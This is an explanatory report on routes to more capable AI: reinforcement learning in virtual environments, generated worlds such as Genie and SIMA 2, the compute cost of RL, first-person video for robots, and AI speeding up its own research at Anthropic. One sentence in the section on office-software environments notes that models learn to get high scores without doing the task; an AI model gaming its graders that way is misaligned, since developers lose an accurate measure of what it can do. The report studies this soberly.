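For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that sell them environments. One common type of environment contains a copy of a software project with a known bug, along with an operating system and editing tools. The model receives a written instruction to fix the bug, then reads files, changes code and runs it. It makes many separate attempts, perhaps 64. A grading program runs the project's tests on each result and scores it 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

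The training algorithm then turns the scores into changes to the model's parameters. GRPO, a widely used method, compares attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive advantage makes an attempt's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, its advantage is 7.9 and each failure's is −0.13, so the update mainly reinforces the success. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to compare.

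Tasks have to suit the model's current ability. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may drop the task and move on to harder ones, including some the model could not solve when training began.

All these attempts take a lot of compute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes reinforcement learning as inference-heavy because the model must generate several full answers to each question before it can learn from any of them.

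### From single games to generated worlds

Researchers began with games because scores provide a simple measure of an agent's performance. During the 2010s DeepMind trained agents that matched or beat people at many Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, but these agents could do little beyond the games they had trained on. In 2016 OpenAI tried to broaden the range of tasks with Universe, a platform where an agent could use more than a thousand games, websites and programs through a screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. Agents at the time lacked any knowledge of language or of what web pages were for. In 2018 OpenAI replaced Universe with a narrower collection of console games.

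In 2019 the AI researcher Jeff Clune proposed that AI should also create the worlds it trains in. His "AI-generating algorithms" would simultaneously search for better networks, learning methods and environments. *SIMA 2* (DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) recounts his suggestion that a neural network able to predict the next state of any world could supply every kind of environment. Clune was inspired by natural evolution, and if the search were no more efficient than evolution, it might need the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

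DeepMind built a more modest version. XLand (2021) generated simple 3D games automatically by varying the terrain, objects and goals, and chose tasks that suited each agent's ability. The trained agents could make a reasonable attempt at hide-and-seek or capture the flag without having practised either. AdA (2023) trained on a larger range of such tasks and could work out an unfamiliar one within a few tries, about as quickly as people, with no change to its parameters. Both projects trained and tested agents in one family of simple worlds, so neither result shows that the ability extends beyond it.

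Other researchers have replaced the hand-built simulator with a world model, a network that learns to predict the result of each action. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of lessons. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed, while experienced human players need about 20 minutes.

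Dreamer 4 found diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). It learned a world model from recorded play and practised inside the model's predictions. It easily beat an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data, and also beat versions that only imitated the recordings. This is good evidence that practice in a learned world model can improve an agent beyond what it learns from recordings alone. But the world model was itself learned from recordings, so this approach gets more out of recorded data but still depends on it.

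DeepMind's Genie models come closest to Clune's universal simulator. Genie 2 could sustain a world for up to 20 seconds, as Jackson (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Genie 3, from August 2025, turned a written description into a world that a user or agent could explore at 24 frames a second for several minutes. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor with sound, better physics and people who move naturally. Google's top-tier subscribers got access to it on 18 November, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

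These worlds still lose consistency quickly. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* gives "multiple minutes" for Genie 3, so the improvement is uncertain. Going from 20 seconds in December 2024 to two minutes in October 2026 implies a doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a generated world would last a 40-hour working week in about 2034. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and agents may not need to practise a long task all at once. Still, ordinary software keeps track of its own state indefinitely, which helps to explain why companies train office agents in copies of programs instead.

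### What SIMA 2 learned

SIMA 2 is the most informative test of the simulated-world approach so far. DeepMind trained a small version of its language model Gemini on recordings of people playing 3D games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The agent sees only the screen and acts only through a keyboard and mouse. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as experienced players. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

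The SIMA Team also let the agent train itself in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to it. One Gemini model set tasks, and another watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of practice. Because Gemini gave the scores, they might partly reflect Gemini's biases. The agent's progress in the game is better evidence of improvement. After training on tasks that Gemini chose, it got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, and built a shelter within an hour.

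In the last experiment, the agent practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and then tried tasks in natural landscapes. It improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks. The tasks mainly involved navigating to an object, such as a red mushroom. Clune's whole loop now works with AI supplying the world, the task, the agent and the score, but only for very simple skills.

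### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the broadest case for this route. They divide AI's recent past and near future into three eras. In the era of simulation, agents mastered closed problems with clear scores. In the era of human data, language models became far more general by imitating people, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. In the coming era of experience, they expect agents to combine that generality with the ability to make discoveries.

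In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect four changes in AI agents. Agents will learn continuously over months or years, whereas language models now mostly handle short, separate conversations. They will act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text. Their rewards will come from measured results, and they will reason in whatever way works best, even if it looks nothing like human thought.

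The change in rewards matters most to the argument. An expert who approves or rejects a cake recipe in advance can only reward recipes they already believe are good, so the model cannot learn to surpass their judgement. If people eat the cake and report whether it was good, the model can discover recipes that no expert would have approved. Silver and Sutton suggest that a second network could turn a broad goal such as "improve my fitness" into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust that reward when the user is dissatisfied.

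They say that most of the human data that could improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, but give no figures. They call the transition imminent without giving a date or a threshold, so their essay supports a route to AGI but gives no basis for a timeline. They admit that the agents of the simulation era never learned to handle messy real problems. They expect the next attempt to go better because agents can now operate ordinary computers and reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning.

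The evidence so far favours combining human data with training in virtual environments. Agents that learned from scratch generalised badly, and much of SIMA 2's flexibility comes from Gemini. But Gemini models without game training succeeded at only 3–7% of SIMA 2's tasks, so pretraining alone was not enough. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's account, however, describes Silver's new company as scaling up reinforcement learning without pretraining or any human data.

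### Copies of office software

Most training of this kind now takes place in software. Maths and coding came first, and developers have since bought copies of websites, spreadsheets, financial terminals and customer databases. In these, an agent might have to build a sales table or find the cheapest flat for certain dates. Barber and Denain report fast growth in this sort of office work and rising demand for longer tasks that span several programs.

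SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. The table gives typical prices. The last row comes from Mechanize, which sells environments and so has an interest in persuading customers to buy expensive ones.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
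| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Computation spent training on one task | $2,400 |

Other guesses at the cost of computation per task vary widely. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put it at $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task. A reader replied that training would take closer to 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the post's price of $0.10 to $1 per attempt.

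Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200–2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to five million tasks. Training on all of them at $2,400 each would cost another $1.2–12 billion. Because computation is the larger expense, cheap, badly made tasks are a false economy. Mechanize therefore predicts in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers will soon pay much more per task.

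Quality control is a bigger obstacle to making more tasks than money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and that checking their work was harder still. One complained that most copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Each grader also needs repeated testing, because models learn to get high scores without doing the task. Training in virtual environments therefore replaces the limit on data with a limit on good tasks, which people still mostly have to write. SIMA 2 uses a model to set tasks, which suggests a way around this limit, but so far only in games.

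It is much harder to find out how much training in virtual environments has improved models. Companies rarely publish how a model's abilities change with the number of tasks it trains on, so outsiders have to use general progress to infer the gains.

### Where environments enter a forecast

Virtual environments can change three terms in a trend-based forecast. They raise the limit on data, so a forecaster who expected progress to stop when web data ran out has to choose a later date or drop the date. They add a second kind of training compute, which can grow at a different rate from pretraining compute. They can also change how much ability improves with each extra unit of compute, which changes the slope of the trend.

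Few published forecasts model training environments as a separate factor. Cotra's biological anchors report comes closest, because it estimates that training requires more compute when the effective horizon is longer, but it does not model whether suitable tasks would be available. Simple extrapolations of METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index assume that companies will keep building equally useful environments, because the past trends include the benefit of every environment they built.

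Todd counts reinforcement learning among his sources of progress but does not calculate his probabilities from it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) directly estimates the returns from scaling it and concludes that they are poor enough to lengthen timelines, though he does not say by how much.

### From the simulator to real work

Skills can transfer from simulation to the physical world. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation and then used it to control a real robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube, though it succeeded on the hardest scrambles only about one time in five. OpenAI varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes so much that the real hand was one more variation. Genie's unlimited supply of worlds could serve the same purpose.

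Varied training worlds help only if they are accurate in the ways that matter. Google calls Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to AGI. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that an agent trained on inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. Objects in Genie 4's worlds still change or vanish without warning. SIMA 2 coped with photorealistic scenes after training in games, which is encouraging. But those scenes were also simulated, and the SIMA Team reported no test on a robot.

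Skills also have to transfer from one kind of task to another. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15% lower on competition maths and 20% lower on hard science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, and they are small for a model that learned a new way of acting. But playing in 3D worlds did not improve the model's abstract reasoning, which counts against the idea that enough practice in games would by itself produce general intelligence. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks, though easy to produce, transfer less well to other abilities than other kinds of task do.

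Virtual training environments resemble real work most closely in software, because a copied repository has the same code and tests as the original. The copy mostly leaves out people, such as the colleague who knows why the code is strange or the customer who changes the specification. Results on real work suggest that this omission matters, since maintainers would reject many AI code changes that pass the tests, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take half a day or more.

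The best reply is that agents could learn from real work instead of simulations, as Silver and Sutton propose. Some companies already turn records of how customers use their products into training tasks. This avoids the problem of inaccurate simulation but is much slower. An agent can attempt an hour-long coding task 64 times in parallel and start the next round an hour later. If its goal is to launch a product that sells, it may have to wait three months for the sales figures, and a hundred consecutive rounds would take 25 years. Learning on the job therefore suits work with quick feedback, and agents would have to learn most of the judgement needed to run companies or plan research in some other way.

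### Work that no program can score

Much valuable work has no automated test. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that even in programming, some solutions are much better designed than others that pass the same tests. If reinforcement learning improves only the part of a job that a program can check, it will produce the uneven AI that Todd worries about.

Developers usually have another model do the grading, using a written list of criteria. SIMA 2's grader worked this way, after the SIMA Team adjusted its instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. This is an advance for tasks that are much easier to grade than to do, such as reaching a campfire. It should work less well when grading a task is nearly as hard as doing it. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a model trained on inaccurate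 scores learns the grader's mistakes.

Silver and Sutton would rely on measured results such as profit, exam marks, error rates or energy use. They are right that such signals are everywhere, but many are slow or depend on much besides the agent's work. A company's annual profit, for example, is little help in judging whether one memo in March was good. Jobs such as tutoring are more promising, because a test can measure within days what a student has learned. If reinforcement learning spreads this way, AI should improve at jobs roughly in order of how soon their results become clear, and a forecast of AGI depends on the slowest of them.

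### How much computation each gain needs

Even with perfect environments, training could take too much compute. From OpenAI's charts of o1, Ord estimated that matching the performance gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking time takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He checked this estimate against o1's successor, o3. Across the two models, OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute about 10,000-fold, and scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 26% to 88%, roughly as his estimate predicts.

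Ord estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He builds on earlier estimates that a generation's extra pretraining is worth a thousandfold increase in thinking time, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. For Grok 4, he calculates, this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the original and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

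One reason for the poor returns is that the model learns little from each attempt. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single pass or fail, whereas in pretraining every token tests a prediction. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

On Ord's reading, OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew about a hundredfold between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 1,000-fold a year. Now that reinforcement learning uses most training compute, its share can grow only as fast as the total. The table shows how long reinforcement learning alone would take to produce a gain equivalent to one GPT generation. The second row covers the case where better methods double the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, as in the study that Epoch AI cited against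 Ord.

| Increase needed for one GPT generation | Growing 1,000x a year, as in 2025 | Growing 5x a year | 5x a year, with methods also 3x more efficient each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000x (Ord) | 2 years | 8.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 1,000x (gain doubled) | 1 year | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |

In both rows, slowing from 1,000-fold to fivefold growth cuts progress from this source by more than three-quarters. Better methods make up part of the loss. Pretraining that grew fivefold a year would deliver a generation in 2.9 years, so on Ord's figures companies would eventually do better to shift more of their computation back to pretraining.

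Epoch AI's reply is strongest on what Ord's charts leave out. The charts follow a single maths test, but since o3, companies have worked mainly on applying reinforcement learning to new fields. Training can also enable a model to do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking. Later models also need less thinking for the same result. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Ord's figure of a million is therefore best read as an estimate for repeating the same training with more computation, which no company intends to do.

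Longer tasks, however, require more computation per attempt. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, the hardest tasks an agent can usefully practise become eight times longer each year. If the tokens per attempt grow in proportion, fivefold growth in computation would allow about 40% fewer attempts each year. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as well, the number of attempts would nearly double each year, so this route depends heavily on methods continuing to improve.

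If Ord is right about the returns and nothing replaces them, time horizons should grow more slowly during 2027. If they are still doubling about every four months at the end of that year, that would be good evidence that better environments and methods matter more than his estimate implies.

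## Augmented reality and first-person recordings as a route

Virtual environments capture little of what people do with their hands, and people have written little of that skill down. A plumber can feel when a joint is tight enough, and a good cook knows from the sound of a pan when to turn down the heat. Some people therefore look to augmented reality (AR) devices for the missing data. These glasses or headsets overlay information on the wearer's view, and they can record what the wearer sees and hears, where they look, and what they do with their hands. A model trained on enough of these recordings might learn physical work and the unwritten know-how behind it. It could then advise wearers as they worked and learn from whether the advice helped.

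This argument rests on three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that recordings would add a great deal of data as public text runs short. The second is that they would provide a different kind of data, because they connect what people see with how they move. The third is that wearers would correct the model while they worked, which is impossible with archived video. Only this live correction needs AR. A phone on a head strap is enough for the first two, and many of the people now recording this data use one.

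### How first-person datasets grew

*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) presented 3,670 hours of first-person video of daily life from 931 camera wearers in nine countries. Meta, which took part, had already started Project Aria, which makes research glasses that record video and track the wearer's gaze. The later Ego-Exo4D dataset shows skilled activities from both the wearer's viewpoint and surrounding cameras. Researchers used these collections mostly to train programs that recognise activities, and only later to train robots.

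Robot makers now want first-person footage because the alternative, teleoperation, needs a robot and a trained person to steer it through every task. The data company Micro1 receives over 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people, according to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026). Lightwheel, another data company, has openly released 100,000 hours, according to *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026). In August 2026 the robot maker Dyna Robotics announced a model trained on over a million hours and said it could see a path to ten million. The interest may extend beyond robotics, since a start-up that pays gig workers for such video told Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, that its customers include three frontier AI labs.

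From Ego4D to Dyna's million hours, the largest first-person video datasets doubled in size about every seven months. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites a similar rate for language models, whose training datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If first-person video keeps doubling about every seven months, the largest dataset will reach ten million hours in the summer of 2028. The Chinese retailer JD hopes to reach that size a few months earlier, with up to 600,000 people recording, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026).

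### Whether human video improves robots

To turn a video into training data, software estimates the position of the hands in each frame and translates these positions into movements a robot could make. A model learns to predict the movements from the image and a written instruction. It then trains on far fewer demonstrations with the actual robot.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested how much the amount of video matters. They trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, then gave each the same robot demonstrations, at most 100 per task, for five fiddly tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score on a real robot, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. They also fitted a scaling law:

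L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the error in predicting people's hand movements in videos the model has not seen, and D is the amount of training video. Zheng and colleagues give D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error above about 3,000 hours, so the unit is probably thousands of hours. If so, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, and the error reaches zero at three million hours. Since no model can predict people perfectly, the error must level off before then. Zheng and colleagues saw no leveling off up to 20,000 hours and did not extrapolate further.

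Human video can also be better training data than the same amount of robot data. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then gave both the same extra training on 15 robot tasks. The two models predicted robot movements about equally well on those tasks. On 25 other tasks, the model trained on human video had 20% lower error. Adding more robot data had not helped with these unfamiliar tasks, probably because it came from a narrow range of laboratory scenes. The abstract also reports success rates 52.5% and 90% higher on a real robot, but those trials compared pretraining on human video with no such pretraining.

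Robot data may still be necessary. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found that human video nearly doubled a robot's performance in situations that appeared only in the human data. They saw this gain only in models already trained on a sufficiently large and varied set of robot data. If the starting model is strong enough, a small amount of video can improve performance substantially. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports a relative improvement of over 42% on unseen tasks from 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots.

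The largest open study, *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes from much the same group as *HumanScale* and measures success at 50 simulated tasks. From 100 to 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase in human video raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points under familiar conditions and 16 when the backgrounds changed. Human video also reduced the need for robot demonstrations. With changed backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after five demonstrations per task than a model trained without it did after 50. On physical robots, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the success rate at 20 tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, without training on those tasks.

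*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. Success at simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Each figure is based on 240 trials, so either gain could be due to chance. The models got better at predicting where the wrist would move, but not consistently better at predicting its rotation or the position of the fingertips.

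Dyna tested the widest range of video hours. According to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, its model's average score on 14 tasks, after some training on robots, rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90% at a million. Dyna designed and scored these tests itself and has not released the model or the data, so outsiders cannot check the results.

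| Study | Human video, in hours | Test | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | 5 tasks, real robot | 30 to 71 | 32 |
| Ma and colleagues, *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 10,000 | 50 simulated tasks, new backgrounds | 25 to 58 | 16 |
| Dyna Robotics | 1,000 to 1 million | 14 tasks, company's own | 20 to 53 | 11 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 18 to 1,850 | Simulated kitchen tasks | 38 to 44 and 40 to 45 | 3 |

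The tests differ too much to average, but some of the variation in their results can be explained. Yuan and colleagues trained and tested their robots in the same simulated kitchens, and *Open-HumanWAM* also shows small gains under familiar conditions. Yuan and colleagues' disappointing result for fingers may partly reflect their use of fingertip positions to describe hand movements, since Zheng and colleagues found joint angles more reliable. Human video clearly helps robots cope with unfamiliar scenes, but the evidence that it teaches fine finger control is mixed.

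### What a million wearers would record

If a million people wore recording glasses for two hours a day, they would produce 730 million hours of recordings a year. That is about 200,000 times the size of Ego4D and 730 times the size of Dyna's training set. If the largest dataset kept growing at the rate it has since Ego4D, it would reach this size in spring 2032.

Much of this footage would be useless. *Open-HumanWAM* kept 50,000 of 104,289 hours after removing hidden hands, unreliable tracking and idle time, and Yuan and colleagues kept about a tenth of their 18,000 hours. In The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, the head of one robotics company says that at most five minutes of each hour are usable.

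Wearers would also record the same activities many times, and a model would learn little from the hundredth recording of the same breakfast. In the *Open-HumanWAM* experiments, success rose faster when the extra hours included new tasks and scenes than when they came from the same ones. Nobody has measured how much of a typical wearer's year would be new, so the last row of the next table assumes a tenth.

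The table also extends Dyna's average gain of 11 points per tenfold increase, starting from 53% at a million hours.

| Footage that counts | Hours a year | Extrapolated score on Dyna's 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 730 million | 84% |
| Half | 365 million | 81% |
| A tenth | 73 million | 73% |
| A tenth, of which a tenth is new | 7.3 million | 62% |

Discarding 99% of the footage lowers the score by only 22 points, because each additional point requires more data than the last. For the same reason, the full 730 million hours help less than one might expect. Even these scores may be too high, because Dyna's last tenfold increase in data added only eight points. The scores are also for 14 tasks on which the robot had extra training.

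AR glasses may not be needed to collect this much. 易 describes a clothing factory that pays its workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour to wear a camera while they sew. At that rate, 730 million hours would cost about $1 billion, which is what Anthropic reportedly considered spending on virtual environments in a year. At the 100 to 300 yuan an hour that buyers pay for such data, the same hours would cost $10–30 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Glasses would mainly help if people bought them for other reasons and agreed to share the recordings.

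Many workers would not agree to wear a camera, which would also record colleagues, customers and family members who never had a choice. The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried* describes workers in India who fear that the recordings will help to replace them, or that employers will use the cameras to track their speed and idle time. Privacy laws also limit recording, and they vary from place to place. No reliable estimate exists of how much footage refusals and the law would rule out, but more would be lost from some settings than others. Hospitals, law firms and private homes have strong reasons to refuse cameras, and people use a lot of unwritten skill there.

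### What video leaves out

A camera can show a hand holding an egg but not how hard the hand is squeezing. The lack of force and touch data limits what a robot can learn from video, however many hours are collected. The robot in *EgoScale* managed bottle caps and syringes partly because people had steered it through each task beforehand. Gloves with pressure sensors could record force, but they would make collection slower and more expensive.

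The claim about unwritten know-how goes well beyond the evidence. These studies measure whether a robot can fold, pour, sort or stack, not whether a model learns why an experienced builder decides to stop work and check a wall. Where the builder looked and what the builder said might be clues, but the models in these studies were trained on images, written instructions and hand movements, without gaze or sound.

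First-person video could also improve the simulated worlds in which robots practise. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model trained on 44,000 hours of such video. Such a model would still have to learn about force from another source.

### Correction by the wearer

Live correction is the most original part of the argument and has the least evidence. The LessWrong post *ar glasses much more than you wanted to know* imagines a new job in which an unskilled person wears AR glasses while a specialist at home tells them what to do. If a model replaced the specialist, it would receive the result of every piece of advice. At ten suggestions an hour, a million wearers would produce 7.3 billion results a year.

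These results would be harder to learn from than scores in a virtual environment. A training program can run 64 attempts at the same virtual task and compare them, but a wearer fixes a particular tap only once. Wearers would also ignore some of the bad advice, so the recordings wouldn't show what would have happened if they had followed it. They would fill in gaps in other advice. Someone told to "tighten it until it's snug" relies on their own sense of touch, so the repair can succeed without the model learning how much force to use. Training on these results might therefore produce a model that gives people excellent advice but can't control a robot well enough to do the same job.

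### Which forecasts need this route

Several targets involve no physical work. A company could build an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher or a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, whose test covers remote jobs, without any recordings of people working with their hands. Office work also relies on unwritten knowledge, but much of it passes through screens, messages and meetings, which ordinary software can record more cheaply than glasses can.

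High-level machine intelligence, full automation of labour, Metaculus's "general" AI and Irpan's target all include physical work. Robots need experience to meet these targets, and human video currently looks like one of the best sources. Alternatives include teleoperation, simulation and learning on the job.

No well-known AGI timeline has a separate term for AR data, so people have argued for this route without quantifying it. The main obstacle is estimating how much footage would be enough. A vice president at Micro1 told Yang that household chores alone would probably take "billions of hours". Extending Dyna's line to 100% gives about 19 billion hours, which would take a million wearers 26 years to record and ten million wearers less than three. The rough agreement means little, since one estimate is a guess by someone who sells the data and the other extrapolates a company's own curve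 far beyond its range. First-person video is a good reason to expect more adaptable robots in the next few years, but it does not yet support a date for AGI.

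## When AI speeds up its own development

Larger models, virtual environments and recordings of people at work improve AI only as fast as researchers can find ways to use them. AI now does part of that research. If its contribution becomes large enough, the yearly growth factor in a trend-based forecast will increase, and extending the old trend will give dates that are too late. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automated AI research makes as much progress in months as would take many years at the current rate.

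### How the loop works

Research by people and AI systems makes AI software more efficient. The same chips can then train a more capable model or run more copies of the old one. Both add to the research effort, which starts the loop again. But ideas get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and this slows the loop.

A simple equation combines these steps:

speed of progress = constant × effort^p / efficiency^q

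Speed here means the yearly growth rate of software efficiency. The exponent p sets how much speed increases with research effort. It is usually below one, because doubling the number of researchers means some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent q sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

The equation also explains why past trends have been so steady. AI companies kept adding researchers and computing power at a fairly constant rate, which roughly offset the growing difficulty of the research. Progress will slow if hiring and the supply of chips slow down, as Todd expects for the 2030s, but it will speed up if AI supplies a large and growing share of the effort.

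### When acceleration sustains itself

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that its effort is proportional to the efficiency of its software. When efficiency doubles, effort doubles too, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p. Harder ideas divide it by 2^q. The time between doublings therefore changes as follows:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^q / 2^p

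Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if p is greater than q, that is, if the extra effort from each doubling speeds research up by more than the harder ideas slow it down. Otherwise AI gives research a boost that gradually fades.

The next table varies only the difficulty of finding new ideas. In every case, doubling the effort makes research 1.8 times as fast, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

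| Extra difficulty after each doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 12, 9, 7, 6, 4 | 3.2 years |
| 1.8x | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2.2x | 12, 15, 18, 22, 27 | 7.8 years |

When AI speeds up its own development, whether progress explodes or slows down depends on small differences in how difficult further progress is. Past data can't show which to expect, because research effort and difficulty rose together. A paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced in a July 2026 METR note models whether the feedback could be strong enough for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better successors.

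Research also needs computing power for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. Acceleration then sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency makes new ideas less than 1.46 times as hard to find. Better software eases this limit by reducing the compute that experiments need, but it helps less with ideas that researchers can test only on very large models.

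Training time also slows the feedback loop, because a better method can speed up AI research only after a company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast acceleration.

AI can change a forecast a great deal without a self-sustaining loop. If a milestone is eight years away in October 2026 at the historical pace of progress, the old trend puts it in October 2034. If progress stays at twice that pace, the milestone arrives in October 2030. If the pace starts at twice the historical rate and doubles every year, it arrives in September 2028. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast progress is now and whether it is still accelerating.

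### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on both questions comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

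Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Before the assessment, METR had considered a marked speedup unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling up computation.

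The main public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much depends on three unreleased Anthropic models, which the company finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer internal models. The released models alone could still be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential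 RSI in 2027*.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

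So far AI has helped mostly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". An assistant can speed up AI development only as far as people have time to direct it, a limit that fully autonomous AI researchers would remove.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data that might stop further progress within 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant one, but has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

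### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see the AECI result but little of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

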